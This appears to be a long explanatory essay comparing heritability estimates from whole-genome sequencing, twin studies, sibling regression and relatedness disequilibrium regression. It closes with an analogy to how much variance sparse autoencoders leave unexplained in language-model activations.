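Two variants of similar frequency can have an r² close to 1, but a rare variant and a common marker cannot. Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg (2013), in *Windfalls and pitfalls*, give the maximum:

max r² = p_B(1 − p_A) / [p_A(1 − p_B)]

Here p_B is the frequency of the rarer allele and p_A that of the marker allele, and neither is above one half. Suppose a mutation arose next to a marker allele, and the mutation now has a frequency of 1% and the marker allele 30%. Even if every copy of the mutation is still next to that marker allele, 29 out of 30 copies of the marker allele don't have the mutation next to them, so the maximum r² is 0.024. If the mutation adds 2 cm to height per copy, a study would need about 18,000 people for an even chance of detecting it by measuring it directly, and about 780,000 if it measured only the marker.

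The same arithmetic counts against the idea that rare variants produce many of the associations GWAS had found at common markers. Wray, Purcell and Visscher (2011), in *Synthetic Associations Created by Rare Variants Do Not Explain Most GWAS Results*, calculated that a variant with a frequency of 1% would have to contribute at least 25 to 100 times the variance seen at a marker with a frequency of 20–50%. If a single rare variant produced each association, the known associations would account for several times the heritability of some traits.

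Researchers can infer some of the variants missing from an array by comparing each person's markers with those of fully sequenced people, a procedure called imputation. Imputation works poorly for very rare variants because few or none of the sequenced people carry them. Whole-genome sequencing reads the DNA directly. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium, 2025) found about 1.5 billion variants, nearly 19 times as many as in the imputed data. Of the trait associations it found for variants with a frequency below 0.01%, 86% were absent from the imputed data, compared with only 2% for variants with a frequency above 10%.

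### The first sequencing estimates

Wainschtein, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Recovery of trait heritability from whole genome sequence data*, applied GREML to the sequenced genomes of 21,620 people. They estimated heritability at 79% for height and 40% for body mass index (BMI). Both figures were close to pedigree heritability, which is estimated from how quickly relatives' similarity falls as their relationship becomes more distant. Most of the increase over array-based estimates came from rare variants that correlated weakly with neighbouring variants. When the researchers limited imputed and sequenced data to the same variants, the two gave almost the same estimates, so the increase did not come from reading those variants more accurately.

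Wainschtein, Jain and colleagues published the study in 2022 as *Assessing the contribution of rare variants to complex trait heritability*, with lower figures. They now had data from 25,465 people and estimated heritability at 68% for height and 30% for BMI, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for height therefore ran from about 48% to 88%, a range wide enough to include both almost no contribution from rare variants and no missing heritability.

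Rare variants make these intervals wide. In the 2019 data, the standard error for height was 2 points with common SNPs alone and 9 points with all the variants. Young (2019) explained in *Solving the missing heritability problem* that two distantly related people typically don't share any particular rare variant. Pairs of people therefore differ little in their similarity at rare variants, which gives GREML little variation from which to estimate heritability. Young also warned that larger samples would not remove every bias. Two people who share a very rare variant probably inherited it from a recent common ancestor, so they may also have similar environments. A few rare variants with very strong effects would also violate GREML's assumption that effects are normally distributed.

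### Heritability in 347,630 genomes

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved the precision problem in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, which *Nature* published online in November 2025. They analysed 40.6 million variants with a frequency above 0.01% in 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry from the UK Biobank. In a sample of this size, an allele at that cutoff has about 70 copies. The standard error of the heritability estimate for height fell from 10 percentage points to 0.6.

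They sorted the variants into four frequency bands (0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–50%) and split each band in two according to how strongly its variants correlated with others nearby. For each of the eight groups, they calculated a separate table of genetic similarity, **A**, and gave it a variance of its own:

var(**y**) = **A**₁σ₁² + **A**₂σ₂² + … + **A**₈σ₈² + **I**σ_e²

The sum of the eight genetic variances, divided by the total variance, is the sequencing heritability.

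Wainschtein and colleagues started with 41 traits and focused on the 34 for which total heritability and the rare-variant part were both statistically distinguishable from zero. They acknowledge that this selection may exaggerate the average contribution of rare variants. For most of the common diseases they analysed, the rare-variant estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Across the 34 traits, sequencing heritability averaged 28.4%, with rare variants contributing 6.3 percentage points and common variants 22.1. The rare-variant share of sequencing heritability ranged from less than 12% for bone mineral density and LDL cholesterol to about 43% for educational attainment, where geographic confounding is a particular concern. The researchers repeated the analysis with an older method, Haseman–Elston regression, and most results agreed. For height, the older method gave an estimate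 of 86.2%, compared with 70.9% in the main analysis, but correcting for people's tendency to choose partners of similar height reduced it to 70.2%.

Coding variants, which lie in the parts of genes that specify proteins, made up 0.71% of the variants but accounted for 21% of the rare-variant heritability. The other 79% came from non-coding DNA. Earlier studies of rare variants had often sequenced only the exome, the 2–3% of the genome that contains the coding regions, so they could not have detected most of the non-coding contribution.

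### The 88% figure and its denominator

Wainschtein and colleagues compared these results with pedigree heritability, which they estimated from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same biobank. For most traits, they modelled the resemblance between two relatives as

πσ_A² + π²σ_NA²

where π is their genetic similarity, about 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The additive part, σ_A², should make siblings resemble each other four times as much as cousins do. The second part, σ_NA², falls off faster, by a factor of sixteen, and is meant to absorb interactions between genes and some effects of a shared home. Only the additive part counts towards pedigree heritability.

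| Trait | Pedigree heritability | Sequencing heritability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 88.2% | 70.9% | 80% |
| HDL cholesterol | 54.1% | 39.8% | 74% |
| Body mass index | 39.2% | 33.9% | 86% |
| Telomere length | 37.7% | 12.7% | 34% |
| White blood cell count | 31.9% | 32.4% | 102% |
| Number of children | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49% |
| Alanine aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) | 14.8% | 19.0% | 129% |

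The ratio of sequencing heritability to pedigree heritability averaged 88% across the 34 traits, with 68 points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. The average includes ratios above 100%, which can only reflect error, since the additive effects of the measured variants cannot exceed the total additive effects. The ratio for the liver enzyme has a standard error of 26 points. Dividing the average sequencing heritability by the average pedigree heritability (about 33.5%) gives a slightly lower ratio, 85%.

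For 15 traits with fairly precise pedigree estimates, Wainschtein and colleagues found no significant difference between the heritability estimated from sequencing and from pedigrees, and suggested that these traits' heritability may no longer be missing. This is convincing for white blood cell count, but less so for waist-to-hip ratio, where the estimates are 24.0% from sequencing and 29.1% from pedigrees. The pedigree estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of 5.1 points. For height and telomere length, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

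The 88% is a share of pedigree heritability, not twin heritability. *Neuroscience News* quoted Loic Yengo, who jointly supervised the study, describing it as an answer to how far genomic methods could replicate twin estimates. The choice of denominator matters much more for some traits than for others. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* gives twin heritabilities of about 80% for height and 70% for BMI. Against these estimates, sequencing accounts for 89% of the heritability of height but only 48% of that of BMI. *Open problems in human trait genetics* notes that "missing heritability" now usually means the gap between genotype and twin estimates, so the 88% does not mean that only 12% is missing in that sense.

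### Variance captured and variants identified

Geneticists can estimate a heritability of 28.4% from sequencing data without knowing which variants produce it. To look for those variants, Wainschtein and colleagues ran a GWAS of each trait in 452,618 people, the original sample plus their relatives. They used a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁹, ten times stricter than usual. They found 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones.

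That works out at about 331 common and 26 rare associations per trait. Each common association explained an average of 0.023% of the variance and each rare one 0.027%, so all of them together explained roughly 8% of the variance in a typical trait. In this dataset, about 20 points of the average trait's variance were therefore hiding and only about 5 were still missing. Larger array-based GWAS have identified more of the common variants, above all for height, but the rare ones are much further from being identified. The significant rare variants accounted for only 11% of rare-variant heritability on average, compared with 31% for the common ones. Nearly two thirds of the significant rare variants had frequencies above 0.1%, because the power to detect rarer ones is still low.

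LDL and HDL cholesterol are exceptions. For both, the significant rare variants accounted for more than a third of rare-variant heritability. In a separate sample of about 67,000 people, the same variants explained 0.9% of the variance in LDL and 1.8% in HDL, or about 34% and 29% of the rare-variant heritability. The result was therefore not just a product of the original sample.

The strongest single association was between a rare short deletion, with a frequency of 0.8%, and alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in blood tests. The deletion raised levels of the enzyme by 1.43 standard deviations and explained about 3% of the variance by itself. It lies in a non-coding stretch of the gene *ASGR1*, outside the regions that exome sequencing covers.

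### A second analysis of the same biobank

Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, estimated heritability from 343,451 UK Biobank genomes. Their sample must have overlapped heavily with that of Wainschtein and colleagues, but they used a different statistical method. They found similar totals, 74.4% against 70.9% for height and 30.9% against 33.9% for BMI.

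The two studies disagree about how much of the BMI figure comes from rare variants. Hawkes and colleagues attributed 0.04 percentage points of the variance to variants with a frequency below 1%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The other study included BMI among its 34 traits, and inclusion required a rare-variant contribution distinguishable from zero. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a commentary, suggests that differences in the teams' quality control and data processing probably explain the disagreement, and advises against reading much into the estimate for any one trait until several groups have repeated it. This seems right, because standard errors measure sampling error, and these two results show that choices about data and method can matter more.

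Hawkes and colleagues estimated that rare variants account for 8.4% of the variance in height. An earlier analysis of 167,348 exomes, *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants*, attributed 21.9% to rare coding variants alone. Both estimates can be right only if coding variants with frequencies below 0.01%, which Hawkes and colleagues left out of their main estimate, contribute a great deal.

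The two teams do agree on where the rare variants for height are. In both studies, 97% of the rare associations considered lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a locus already known from common variants, although some of this overlap is expected by chance because such regions cover about 44% of the genome. Hawkes and colleagues also found that 85% of their replicated rare and low-frequency associations lay within 35,000 letters of a known common variant, in regions covering only about 21% of the genome. Most of the rare variants found so far therefore seem to affect the same genes as the common ones. For height at least, sequencing has found little sign of a separate set of genes that arrays had missed.

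### Ultra-rare variants and other gaps

The main analysis by Wainschtein and colleagues left out more than 760 million variants with a frequency below 0.01%. In a secondary analysis, they added these ultra-rare variants as a ninth group. Unrelated people almost never share such variants, so the researchers treated the similarity between different people as zero and kept one number for each person, which depends on how many ultra-rare variants that person carries. The estimate therefore depends on whether a trait varies more among people who carry more of these variants. Anything else that makes those people's traits more variable would distort the estimate.

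Adding the ultra-rare variants changed the heritability estimates by about 6% in either direction. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports an average addition of only about 0.12%, which suggests that increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. For many traits, the estimated contribution of ultra-rare variants was significantly negative. A share of variance can't be negative, and such a result usually means that the model is wrong, so Wainschtein and colleagues advise caution. The test shows no sign of a large ultra-rare contribution to most traits, but it is too unreliable to rule out a modest one.

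The clearest exception was number of children, whose heritability rose from 7.4% to 12.6% and no longer differed significantly from the pedigree figure of 15.1%. This is plausible because natural selection keeps variants rare if they reduce the number of children people have. However, if ultra-rare variants explained most of the remaining gap across traits, traits under stronger selection should have larger gaps, and Wainschtein and colleagues found no such pattern.

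Hawkes and colleagues had a similar problem with height. When they included alleles with as few as ten copies in the sample, total heritability came to 100.5%, which would leave no room for the environment or measurement error. They attributed the excess to bias, possibly from population structure that they had not fully removed. They then fitted a curve to the results for variants with frequencies above 0.01% and extrapolated it to rarer ones, estimating that ultra-rare variants contribute about 5% of the variance. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

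Some of the remaining gap could also come from DNA that these studies read badly or not at all. The reference genome that Wainschtein and colleagues used lacks about 8% of the human sequence. They estimated that common variants in that 8% would raise common-variant heritability by 4.7%, or about 3 of the 12 missing points. Structural variants, such as long deletions and duplications, are another possible source. The sequencing machines used for the UK Biobank read DNA in short pieces, which makes long changes hard to detect. The UK Biobank consortium found about 13,100 reliable structural variants per person, whereas an earlier study that read longer pieces of DNA found about 22,600. Nobody yet knows how much the undetected variants contribute to heritability.

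## Whether twin studies set the heritability target too high

Sequencing data account for most of the heritability estimated from relatives in the UK Biobank, but for many traits they fall well short of twin estimates. For BMI, they account for only about half of the twin estimate. If twin estimates are too high, finding more variants will not fully close that gap. Twin studies could overestimate heritability if identical twins have more similar environments than the method assumes, or if genes interact in ways that inflate the result. Two methods of estimating heritability within families avoid most of these problems.

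### Unequal environments and similar partners

The twin formula doubles the difference between two correlations, so it also doubles any error in that difference. It relies on the equal-environments assumption that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Dressing identical twins alike doesn't violate the assumption for height, because clothes don't affect height, but putting them in the same classes might violate it for education.

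Suppose again that identical twins correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins at 0.45, so the formula gives a heritability of 0.70. If 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation arises because their environments are more similar than those of fraternal twins, the correct heritability is 2 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.60. The extra 0.05 raises the heritability estimate by 0.10 and lowers the shared environment estimate from 0.15 to 0.10.

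Twin studies would greatly overestimate heritability only if the equal-environments assumption were far from true. Across all the twin studies that Polderman and colleagues pooled, identical twins correlated at 0.64 and the formula gave a heritability of 0.60. For the true figure to be 0.30, identical twins' more similar environments would have to contribute 0.15 of the 0.64, or nearly a quarter of the correlation.

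Assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners like themselves, lowers twin estimates of heritability. If tall people marry tall people, their children receive similar height variants from both parents, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. If partners' genetic values for the trait correlate at 0.1, fraternal twins share 55%, and with a true heritability of 0.80 the twin formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.55) × 0.80 = 0.72. The formula therefore underestimates heritability in this case, although *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists assortative mating among the usual explanations for high twin estimates.

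### Phantom heritability

The formula also assumes that genetic effects add up. Suppose additive effects account for a share A of the variance and interactions between pairs of variants account for a share I. Identical twins share every variant and therefore every pair of variants. Fraternal twins share half of the genetic differences, but only a quarter of the pairs (1/2 × 1/2). With C for the shared environment, the correlations are

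r_MZ = A + I + C

r_DZ = A/2 + I/4 + C

and doubling the difference gives A + 1.5 × I. If A is 0.40 and I is 0.10, the formula gives 0.55, which is higher than the additive share and even higher than the whole genetic contribution of 0.50. A GWAS adds up separate effects, so it could never account for more than 0.40, and 0.15 would still seem to be missing after geneticists had found every variant.

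Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, called this phantom heritability. They expressed it as a share of the apparent figure:

phantom heritability = 1 − (true additive heritability / apparent heritability)

To find out how large it could be, they proposed the limiting-pathway model, in which a trait equals the lowest value among several biological processes, each of which is additive. For example, a cell can assemble a protein complex only as fast as its scarcest component allows, so a variant that increases the supply of one component does nothing for people who are short of another.

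One of their examples has four pathways, each with a heritability of 50%, and siblings who share half of the environmental variance. Identical twins correlate at 62.4% and fraternal twins at 35.4%, so the apparent heritability is 54.0%. Together, the additive effects of all the variants explain only 25.4% of the variance. A geneticist who had found all the variants would therefore believe that 53% of the heritability was still missing.

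Zuk and colleagues applied the model to Crohn's disease, for which GWAS had by then identified 71 loci. These loci explained 10.8% of the variance in underlying susceptibility, or 21.5% of an apparent heritability of 50%. A three-pathway model that matches how common the disease is and how often siblings of patients develop it has a true additive heritability of only 18.6%. The remaining 31.4 points, or 62.8% of the apparent heritability, are phantom heritability and make up 80% of the part that seemed to be missing. The same 71 loci would explain about 58% of the true heritability.

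Zuk and colleagues used the model to show what was possible and did not claim that Crohn's disease works this way. They expected geneticists to find many more variants. The total heritability of Crohn's disease is also uncertain. A Swedish nationwide twin study, *Heritability of Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis*, estimated it at 0.78. The study concluded from the gap between that and the GWAS figure that much of the genetics of inflammatory bowel disease remains undiscovered, but the gap does not imply this if interactions are strong.

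Studies could easily miss interactions of this size. Zuk and colleagues considered two variants in different pathways, each with a frequency of 20% and each raising the risk of a disease 1.3-fold. A study needs about 4,900 people to have a 50% chance of detecting either variant, but about 450,000 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction between them. That GWAS have not found many interactions is therefore weak evidence that they are unimportant.

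### Evidence that interactions contribute little on average

The limiting-pathway model fits height poorly. In *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*, Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) applied the model to a Danish study in which height correlated at 0.89 between identical twins and 0.47 between fraternal twins. Interactions should pull the fraternal correlation below half of the identical one, but 0.47 is slightly above half of 0.89. The model can match these numbers only if a large shared-environment effect raises the fraternal correlation. With four pathways, 61% of the heritability would be phantom, but the shared environment would have to account for 39% of the variance in height, compared with 5% under the additive model. Stringer and colleagues considered such a large shared-environment effect unreasonable and noted that adoption studies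 tend to support the twin estimates.

This argument is weaker for traits with low heritability, where the model can produce a lot of phantom heritability with only a modest shared environment. But the model also assumes that the pathways are unrelated and have the same average value. Many genes affect more than one process, so some correlation between pathways seems likely. For blood triglycerides, a correlation of 0.2 between four pathways cuts phantom heritability from 49% to 28%. With two pathways, shifting the average of one by a standard deviation roughly halves phantom heritability. Negative correlations between pathways would increase it.

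Strong interactions between genes can also produce very little interaction *variance*. If allele B changes the effect of allele A but only 1% of people carry B, then A has nearly the same effect in almost everyone, and that effect appears additive in a GWAS. Stringer and colleagues cite a yeast study that found substantial interaction variance for some of 46 traits. The study used a cross between two strains, so every allele had a frequency of one half, the frequency at which interactions are likely to contribute most. In dairy cattle, whose allele frequencies are closer to those of a natural population, SNPs capture 79% of the additive genetic variance in milk yield, with a standard error of 5 points.

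Data from relatives mostly agree with this. Resemblance due to interactions should fall off faster than additive resemblance in more distant relatives. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* compared six classes of relatives for type 2 diabetes, coronary artery disease and hypertension in pregnancy. The pattern was consistent with a shared environment, but not with interactions alone or dominance alone. The sequencing estimate of 70.9% for height is further evidence, since it is more than twice the 33% that the four-pathway model allows, and Stringer and colleagues cite simulations in which interactions did not inflate GREML estimates.

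### Sibling regression

In sibling regression, the method behind the early estimate of 0.8 for height from full siblings, researchers test whether pairs who share more DNA are also more alike. The proportion shared varies by chance around one half, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If s is the proportion a pair shares, the expected correlation is

r = C + s × h²

With a heritability of 0.60 and a shared environment of 0.10, pairs who share 54% of their DNA should correlate at 0.424 and pairs who share 46% at 0.376. If these correlations are plotted against the fraction of DNA shared, the slope of the line is the heritability. The shared environment raises all the points equally, so it doesn't affect the slope.

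A difference of 0.048 between correlations is hard to measure. For a trait on which siblings are only weakly correlated, the standard error of the heritability estimate is roughly 1 / (0.04 × √N), where N is the number of pairs. The error is therefore 18 percentage points for 20,000 pairs, 9 points for 80,000 and 3.5 points for 500,000. This is why *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* reported large standard errors even with almost 20,000 sibling pairs from the UK Biobank.

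The method's great advantage is that chance decides which stretches of DNA a child inherits. The guide *How to estimate heritability* notes that this makes the variation around 50% approximately independent of most environmental influences, including the effects of the parents' genes on how they raise their children. Regional differences and the similar treatment of identical twins do not affect the estimate either. Because siblings inherit long stretches of DNA together, the estimate also includes the effects of very rare variants that no GWAS has measured.

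Sibling regression can still be wrong if siblings influence each other, for example if one sibling's genes make the other more likely to smoke. Interactions between genes also inflate its estimate, though less than they inflate the twin estimate. If relatives share a fraction s of their DNA, additive effects contribute A × s to their correlation and pairwise interactions contribute I × s². The slope at s = 1/2 is then A + I, while the twin formula gives A + 1.5 × I. Assortative mating cannot explain a difference between the two methods, because it lowers both estimates by the same amount. *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* derives an equation for siblings in which assortative mating adds the same amount for every pair, however much DNA they share, so the slope is too low by as much as the twin estimate is.

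### Relatedness disequilibrium regression

Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) relies on the same lottery of inheritance but can use any two people whose parents have all given DNA. If the parents of one person are related to the parents of another, their children should be related too, by half the total relatedness between the two sets of parents. In practice the children are slightly more or less related than that, purely by chance. Researchers test whether pairs with a chance excess are more alike, using the model

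covariance of two people = v_g × R + v_e × R_par + c × R_cross

plus a residual for each person. R is the relatedness of the two people, R_par that of their parents, and R_cross that of each person to the other's parents. Heritability is v_g divided by the total variance. The other two terms absorb environmental influences that go along with the parents' genes.

Parental influence of this kind can badly distort estimates from relatives. Suppose a mother's genes make her fond of reading, and she fills the house with books. Her children may do better at school whether or not they inherit those genes. The geneticists who developed RDR simulated a trait with a heritability of 40% on which parents' genes also acted through upbringing. Comparing relatives of different degrees gave an average estimate of 93%, and adding a term for a shared family home reduced it only to 83%. RDR gave 39% and sibling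 regression 40%.

RDR also largely excludes interactions, because nearly all pairs of people in a large sample are only distantly related. Two people who have inherited 4% of their DNA from the same recent ancestors share only about 0.16% of pairs of variants, so interactions barely affect their resemblance. Zuk and colleagues had already proposed a method based on this. In simulations of their four-pathway trait, the method estimated heritability at 25.8% on average, close to the true 25.4%.

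RDR requires DNA from both parents, which few studies have, and it can miss recent mutations. In a simulation, it captured about 88% of the contribution of variants with frequencies between 0.1% and 1%. Effects of close relatives on each other can also bias its estimates, but such relatives make up a tiny fraction of the pairs.

### Within-family results

The 2018 study that introduced RDR covered 14 traits in 54,888 Icelanders. It estimated heritability at 55.4% for height (standard error 4.4 points) and 17.0% for educational attainment (standard error 9.4). Comparing relatives in the same sample, with an allowance for a shared family home, gave estimates 22.6 points higher for height and 35.4 points higher for education.

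Twin estimates were available for nine of the traits, but they came from Sweden because Iceland had too few identical twins. They exceeded the RDR estimates by an average of 33.2 points and Icelandic sibling-regression estimates by 26.4 points. The 6.8-point difference between the two within-family methods gives a rough idea of how much interactions could matter. If pairwise interactions caused all of that difference, they would add about 10 points to the twin formula's result, less than a third of the gap between the twin and RDR estimates. However, the sibling estimates were imprecise, and some of the gap could reflect real differences between Icelanders and Swedes.

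The largest sibling study so far is a 2025 preprint, *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, which covers 14 traits in people of diverse ancestries. The table shows six of its estimates, three of them for traits that the sequencing study also analysed:

| Trait | Sibling regression | Sequencing (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.40 (0.03) |
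| Smoking | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.17 (0.015) |
| Number of children | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.075 (0.01) |
| Alcohol consumption | 0.18 ± 0.04 | not analysed |
| Asthma | 0.34 ± 0.06 | not analysed |
| Talking versus listening (a personality question) | 0.48 ± 0.13 | not analysed |

The two methods agree on type 2 diabetes. For smoking, sibling regression gives about twice the sequencing figure, and the difference is too large to be chance if the ± values are standard errors. Gene interactions, very rare variants, differences between the samples and siblings' influence on each other's smoking could all contribute. The preprint describes its estimates as larger than what GWAS has accounted for, but it also finds shared environmental effects on behaviour and diabetes risk that may have inflated comparisons between families.

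Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes*, applied sibling regression to about 80,000 pairs and 15 outcomes. They found sizeable genetic influences on height, BMI, cognitive performance, risk tolerance and wellbeing. For educational attainment and labour market outcomes, the robust evidence was for the influence of the family environment. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* gives their heritability estimate for education as 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −11% to 26%, which includes zero and the Icelandic 17% but not the roughly 40% typical of twin studies. The same commentary cites a Mexico City estimate of −10%, with a standard error of 11 points. True heritability can't be negative, so that result mainly shows how noisy the method is.

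Family data can lower the explained part of heritability as well as the total. In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) ran GWAS on 178,076 siblings, comparing each person's allele count with the average for their own siblings. SNP heritability fell from 0.13 to 0.04 for education, from 0.24 to 0.14 for cognitive ability and from 0.41 to 0.34 for height. It stayed about the same for 21 of the 25 traits, including BMI and cholesterol.

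### Geographic confounding in education and test scores

Sequencing estimates from unrelated people have no such protection, so GREML can mistake regional differences in schools and job markets for genetic effects.

Wainschtein and colleagues tested for this by adding corrections in stages. They first adjusted for 240 principal components, which summarize ancestry, and then grouped participants by birthplace into 10, 20, 50 and 100 clusters. According to *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the estimates for educational attainment and fluid intelligence, a short reasoning test, started at 48–61%, then fell to 40–43% with the ancestry correction and 38–40% with coarse birthplace clusters. With the strictest correction, the published figures are 34.7% for education and 32.8% for fluid intelligence. The same corrections had essentially no effect on height.

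The estimates were still falling at the finest clustering, so even finer clusters might have lowered them further. The correction could also remove real genetic effects if families with certain variants tended to move to certain places. We cannot tell from unrelated people's DNA which error is larger, so the within-family estimates deserve more weight for these two traits, despite their wide margins of error.

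### The dispute over a twofold overestimate

In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that twin studies overstate heritability about twofold. RDR in Iceland, sibling regression in the 500,000 pairs and sequencing in the UK Biobank each give an average of about 30%, while the twin estimates he collected for the same traits average 50–60%. His best argument is that the three methods rest on different assumptions and independent samples, so they are unlikely to share an error. Sibling regression already includes ultra-rare variants and interactions, so few possible sources of additional heritability remain.

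The agreement among the three studies is less impressive trait by trait. They mostly covered different traits, and for smoking and number of children, two of the methods give estimates that differ by a factor of two or more. The twin figures also come from different populations and often from different measurements. The Danish study of 2026 found an average twin heritability of 44.5% for diseases, so twin studies would overestimate heritability about 1.5-fold if 30% were the right comparison.

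Others think the sequencing study vindicates family-based estimates. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes this case as made by Emil Kirkegaard and a writer known as Cremieux. They argue that for years the strongest objection to high heritability was that nobody could find the genes, and that sequencing has now recovered 88% of pedigree heritability. The sequencing and pedigree estimates came from the same biobank, with the same definitions and measurement error.

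They also attribute the low figure for intelligence to measurement error. The UK Biobank's test is short and has an estimated reliability of only 0.61, so 39% of the variance in scores is noise. Dividing the heritability estimate by 0.61 raises it to about 55%. This correction is legitimate, but it magnifies any geographic confounding left in the estimate by the same factor, and it barely changes the estimates for traits that researchers measure accurately.

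Much of the disagreement comes from which estimate is used as the total heritability. The post calculates that pedigree heritabilities in the sequencing study average only about 60% of typical twin estimates. Recovering 88% of pedigree heritability therefore means recovering roughly half of twin heritability, which is Gusev's figure. The post concludes that the dispute is unresolved and finds the biomedical traits the most puzzling. White blood cell count, for example, has little to do with schooling or the choice of a partner, yet its heritability in the UK Biobank is also well below twin estimates.

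### Height, BMI and education

| Trait | Twin studies | Sequencing | Sibling regression | RDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | about 80% | 70.9% | 70–80% | 55.4% |
| BMI | 65–75% | 33.9% | 39–55% | about 29% |
| Educational attainment | about 40% | 34.7% | 7.6% | 17.0% |

For height, the twin figure is at most moderately too high. Only the Icelandic estimate is far below it, and the method behind that estimate, RDR, misses some rare variants. But the sequencing estimate may be somewhat inflated. If a within-family analysis lowered it by the same 17% that Howe and colleagues measured for SNP heritability, it would fall to about 59%, close to the Icelandic figure.

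BMI is the best candidate for phantom heritability. Sibling regression, which includes interactions, gives estimates 10 to 26 percentage points higher than RDR, which largely excludes them. If pairwise interactions caused the whole difference, the twin formula would give between 44% and 68%, the upper end of which overlaps with the twin estimates. But siblings' effects on each other's eating habits could produce the same pattern, so a firm answer would require using both methods and a twin study in the same population.

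For education, the sequencing estimate of 34.7% is close to the twin estimate of 40%, but the much lower within-family estimates suggest that this agreement is partly a coincidence. Regional differences and parental influence can inflate the sequencing estimate, but they cancel out of the twin formula because both kinds of twins share them. If the twin estimate is also too high, it must be for a different reason, such as identical twins having more similar experiences of school than fraternal twins do.

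## How much a sparse autoencoder leaves out, and how the figure depends on the measure

Geneticists' estimates of missing heritability differ partly because they disagree about the total. The total for an SAE is easier to settle, but reported remainders still range from less than 0.1% of the variance to a third or more. Some of this range comes from real differences between SAEs, such as dictionary width, and the rest comes from which activations researchers include and what they compare the error with.

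### How FVU falls as the dictionary grows

To measure the effect of width, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, taken five sixths of the way through the model. They scaled every activation to the same length and trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. They then divided the error by the error of always guessing the average activation, which makes it an FVU. For an SAE with n latents, k of them active on each token, their fitted formula is

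FVU = A × n^(−α) + B

The first term is a power law, so each doubling of the width reduces it by the same percentage. B is a constant that extra latents do not reduce. All three quantities depend on k:

A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, A is 1.49, α is 0.163 and B is 0.20. For 131,072 latents, the first term is 1.49 × 131,072^(−0.163), or 0.22, and the FVU is 0.42. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

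| Latents | FVU with 32 active | FVU with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Widening the dictionary 64-fold from 16,384 latents removes only 30–35% of the error. Allowing more active latents reduces FVU with less compute, though it makes each token's description longer. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with 128 active has a slightly lower FVU than one eight times as wide with 32 active.

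With about a million latents, 32 of them active, the constant makes up more than half of the remaining error. If the constant is real, it resembles still-missing heritability, which adding participants cannot recover, while the power-law term resembles hiding heritability.

Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B as in GPT-4. They fitted a power law plus a constant to SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20, and the curve levels off above zero. On larger models, with k held fixed, Gao and colleagues needed wider SAEs to reach the same FVU, and the error fell more slowly as width increased.

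The share of variance an SAE explains also depends on its training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained for a specific domain explained about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models, at every L0 tested. This is probably because a narrower range of text contains fewer features, so the same number of latents can cover a larger share of them.

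Figures for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) are hard to compare between studies that use different token positions. Later tokens are harder to reconstruct, possibly because their activations contain more features. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, whereas Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, so the two studies have no token positions in common.

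### Whether the constant is an irreducible error

Gao and colleagues had not expected the formula for the error to need a constant. The error has no strict lower limit above zero, because an SAE with a latent for every possible activation would make no error, even with one active latent per token. But adding the constant made the formula fit much better.

They suggested that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the least structured part might be plain noise. In the conference version of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe training SAEs on pure noise, using random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for activations of similar size from GPT-2 small. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as wide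 for the GPT-2 small activations and about 34 million times as wide for the noise.

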